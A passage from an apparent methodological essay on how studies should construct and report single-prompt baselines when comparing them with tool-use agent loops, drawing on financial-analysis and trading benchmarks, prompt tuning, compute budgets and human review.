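The single prompt also did better on a fourth benchmark, which asks for research reports. GPT-5.2's reports scored 4.61 out of 5 for content with the single prompt and 3.26 with the loop. Jin and colleagues attribute such gaps to the grader, a language model, preferring free-form prose. This explanation fits their own agent, which builds its reports from separate claims, but is less convincing for the plain loop, which writes free-form prose.

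An analyst with a large spreadsheet would be unlikely to ask a model to calculate a correlation from only the first 20,000 characters. However, some products may shorten attachments without the user noticing. If so, the result applies to users of those products, and the paper should say which products they are.

The baseline may also omit a human reviewer. If someone normally checks the answers, a prompt with 80% accuracy can be part of a process that makes far fewer mistakes. The loop is tested without a reviewer too, but this preserves the ranking only if reviewers would catch the errors of both about equally well. That may not hold, because an answer that says Note 14 is missing from the prompt is easier to catch than a margin calculated from the wrong year.

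Researchers sometimes build the one-prompt baseline by removing the tools from the loop's prompt, as Kumar and colleagues did for their default single call. Tuning the single-call prompts by hand closed the gap to the loop, though many of the tuned prompts borrowed steps from a workflow.

Perhaps practitioners don't tune their prompts much either. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 79% wrote prompts by hand, sometimes with help from a model, and only 9% used software to optimize them. But hand-written prompts can still be tested at length. Teams compared versions on real users and asked experts for feedback, and Nof1 reports running extensive experiments before settling on its market data. Since practitioners vary so much, it makes sense to test both a first draft and a carefully tuned version.

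Several of the fixed arms in the document comparisons relied on weak search or shortened files. The comparisons can still support the claim that switching to a loop would help an analyst, since better evidence leads to better answers whatever its source. But they don't show that the loop itself causes the improvement, because the analyst might get the same benefit more cheaply from better search software.

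A study can test whether the loop's advantage comes from finding evidence by adding an arm whose single prompt contains all the text that the loop retrieved. If this arm performs as well as the loop, the advantage came from finding the evidence. The arm wouldn't represent practice, because an analyst could not have known in advance what the loop would find. A study that makes claims about both causes and practice therefore needs at least two fixed prompts, this one and one that an analyst could have written without running the loop.

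A loop with 30 chances to run code has far more resources than a single call. Practitioners may be willing to pay for this, since the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed worried little about model costs and most survey respondents could wait for results. But an analyst could also spend that money on the single prompt, through longer reasoning or a vote over many answers. Voting was enough to beat ReAct on HotpotQA in the original ReAct experiments. The fixed-prompt arm should therefore have the option of using the extra money too.

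A baseline can become outdated during a study. The interviewed teams used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, which now have successors. The leading coding products already run loops, so a single prompt no longer represents common practice, at least in software development. Other fields may change more slowly. Some of the interviewed teams kept older models running because newer ones broke their workflows, so a system can stay in use long after better models are available. A claim that a baseline represents deployed systems would be easier to judge if it included a date and a field of work.

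A failed assumption can exaggerate or understate the loop's advantage. A truncated prompt makes the loop look better than it would against a competent analyst's prompt, while a prompt with exactly the right pages from an answer key makes the loop look worse. The code-writing arm of K and colleagues benefited from a set of questions that code had already solved. Readers need to know the direction of the likely error as well as that it exists.

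### What a fixed prompt does well

A fixed prompt is much better suited to comparing models. Yu and colleagues put all 21 models in the same framework so that differences in returns would mainly reflect how the models reason and decide. If one model buys shares and another sells them on the same day, it can't be because one found a news article the other missed.

Fan and colleagues also attribute differences in returns to the models, because all six had identical tools and goals. But each model ran its own searches, so they could end up with different evidence. A model could earn less because it searched badly or because it misjudged what it found. The combined result may be enough for someone choosing a model for a trading loop, since the model will have to do both, but a researcher who wants to know why one model did better needs to separate the effects of search and judgment.

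Even the LiveTradeBench prompt is not identical across models. Every model gets the same prices and news, but the prompt also lists the model's own past allocations and returns, which differ after the first decisions. Two models can therefore respond differently on day 30 partly because one has been losing money. Researchers could remove this difference by giving every model the same saved account history for a single decision.

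Settings also varied slightly, with most models run at a temperature of 0.3 and GPT-5 and o3 at their providers' defaults. The same wording may suit some models better than others. Agentless, for example, did far better with Gemini 1.5 Pro once Jiang and colleagues had adapted it to that model. Results from a shared prompt may therefore differ from how each model would perform with its own best prompt.

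The rankings may not carry over to other conditions either. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on shares, 6.25%, but lost 33.69% on Polymarket. Across the 21 models, risk-adjusted returns in the two markets were almost uncorrelated. Each model had only one portfolio in each market, so luck could explain some of this. But rankings from one fixed prompt that differ this much between markets are weak evidence of how the same models would rank in a tool-use loop.

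A tool-use loop can also standardize the instructions and tools while each model chooses its own steps. Egg and colleagues, for example, gave most models the same general ReAct prompt and the reasoning models a slightly different one, and avoided tuning either for a particular model.

### What a paper should report

A paper that compares models with a fixed prompt needs no evidence about common practice. A paper that presents the prompt as common practice should report:

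- whose practice it is, in which field and at what date, with the survey, interviews or logs that support this;
- a complete example of the prompt, any limits on its length, and the share of questions for which those limits removed data;
- who tuned each arm, for how long and on which questions, with scores before and after;
- how often the prompt contained the evidence needed for the answer, and how the model scored when it received the text that the loop had found;
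- the tokens, calls, time and money that each arm used, including the cost of preparing the prompt, and whether extra spending improved the single prompt;
- wrong answers and admissions of ignorance as separate figures, with results after human review if the practice includes it;
- the score of a static workflow, since many deployed agents follow fixed steps.

The most direct way to build such a baseline would be to collect it from practitioners. Researchers could ask financial analysts to answer questions like the one about Calder Pumps in their usual way, record what the analysts send to the model and how they check its reply, and then rerun those prompts alongside the loop. If the analysts used several methods, the study would need a separate baseline for each.
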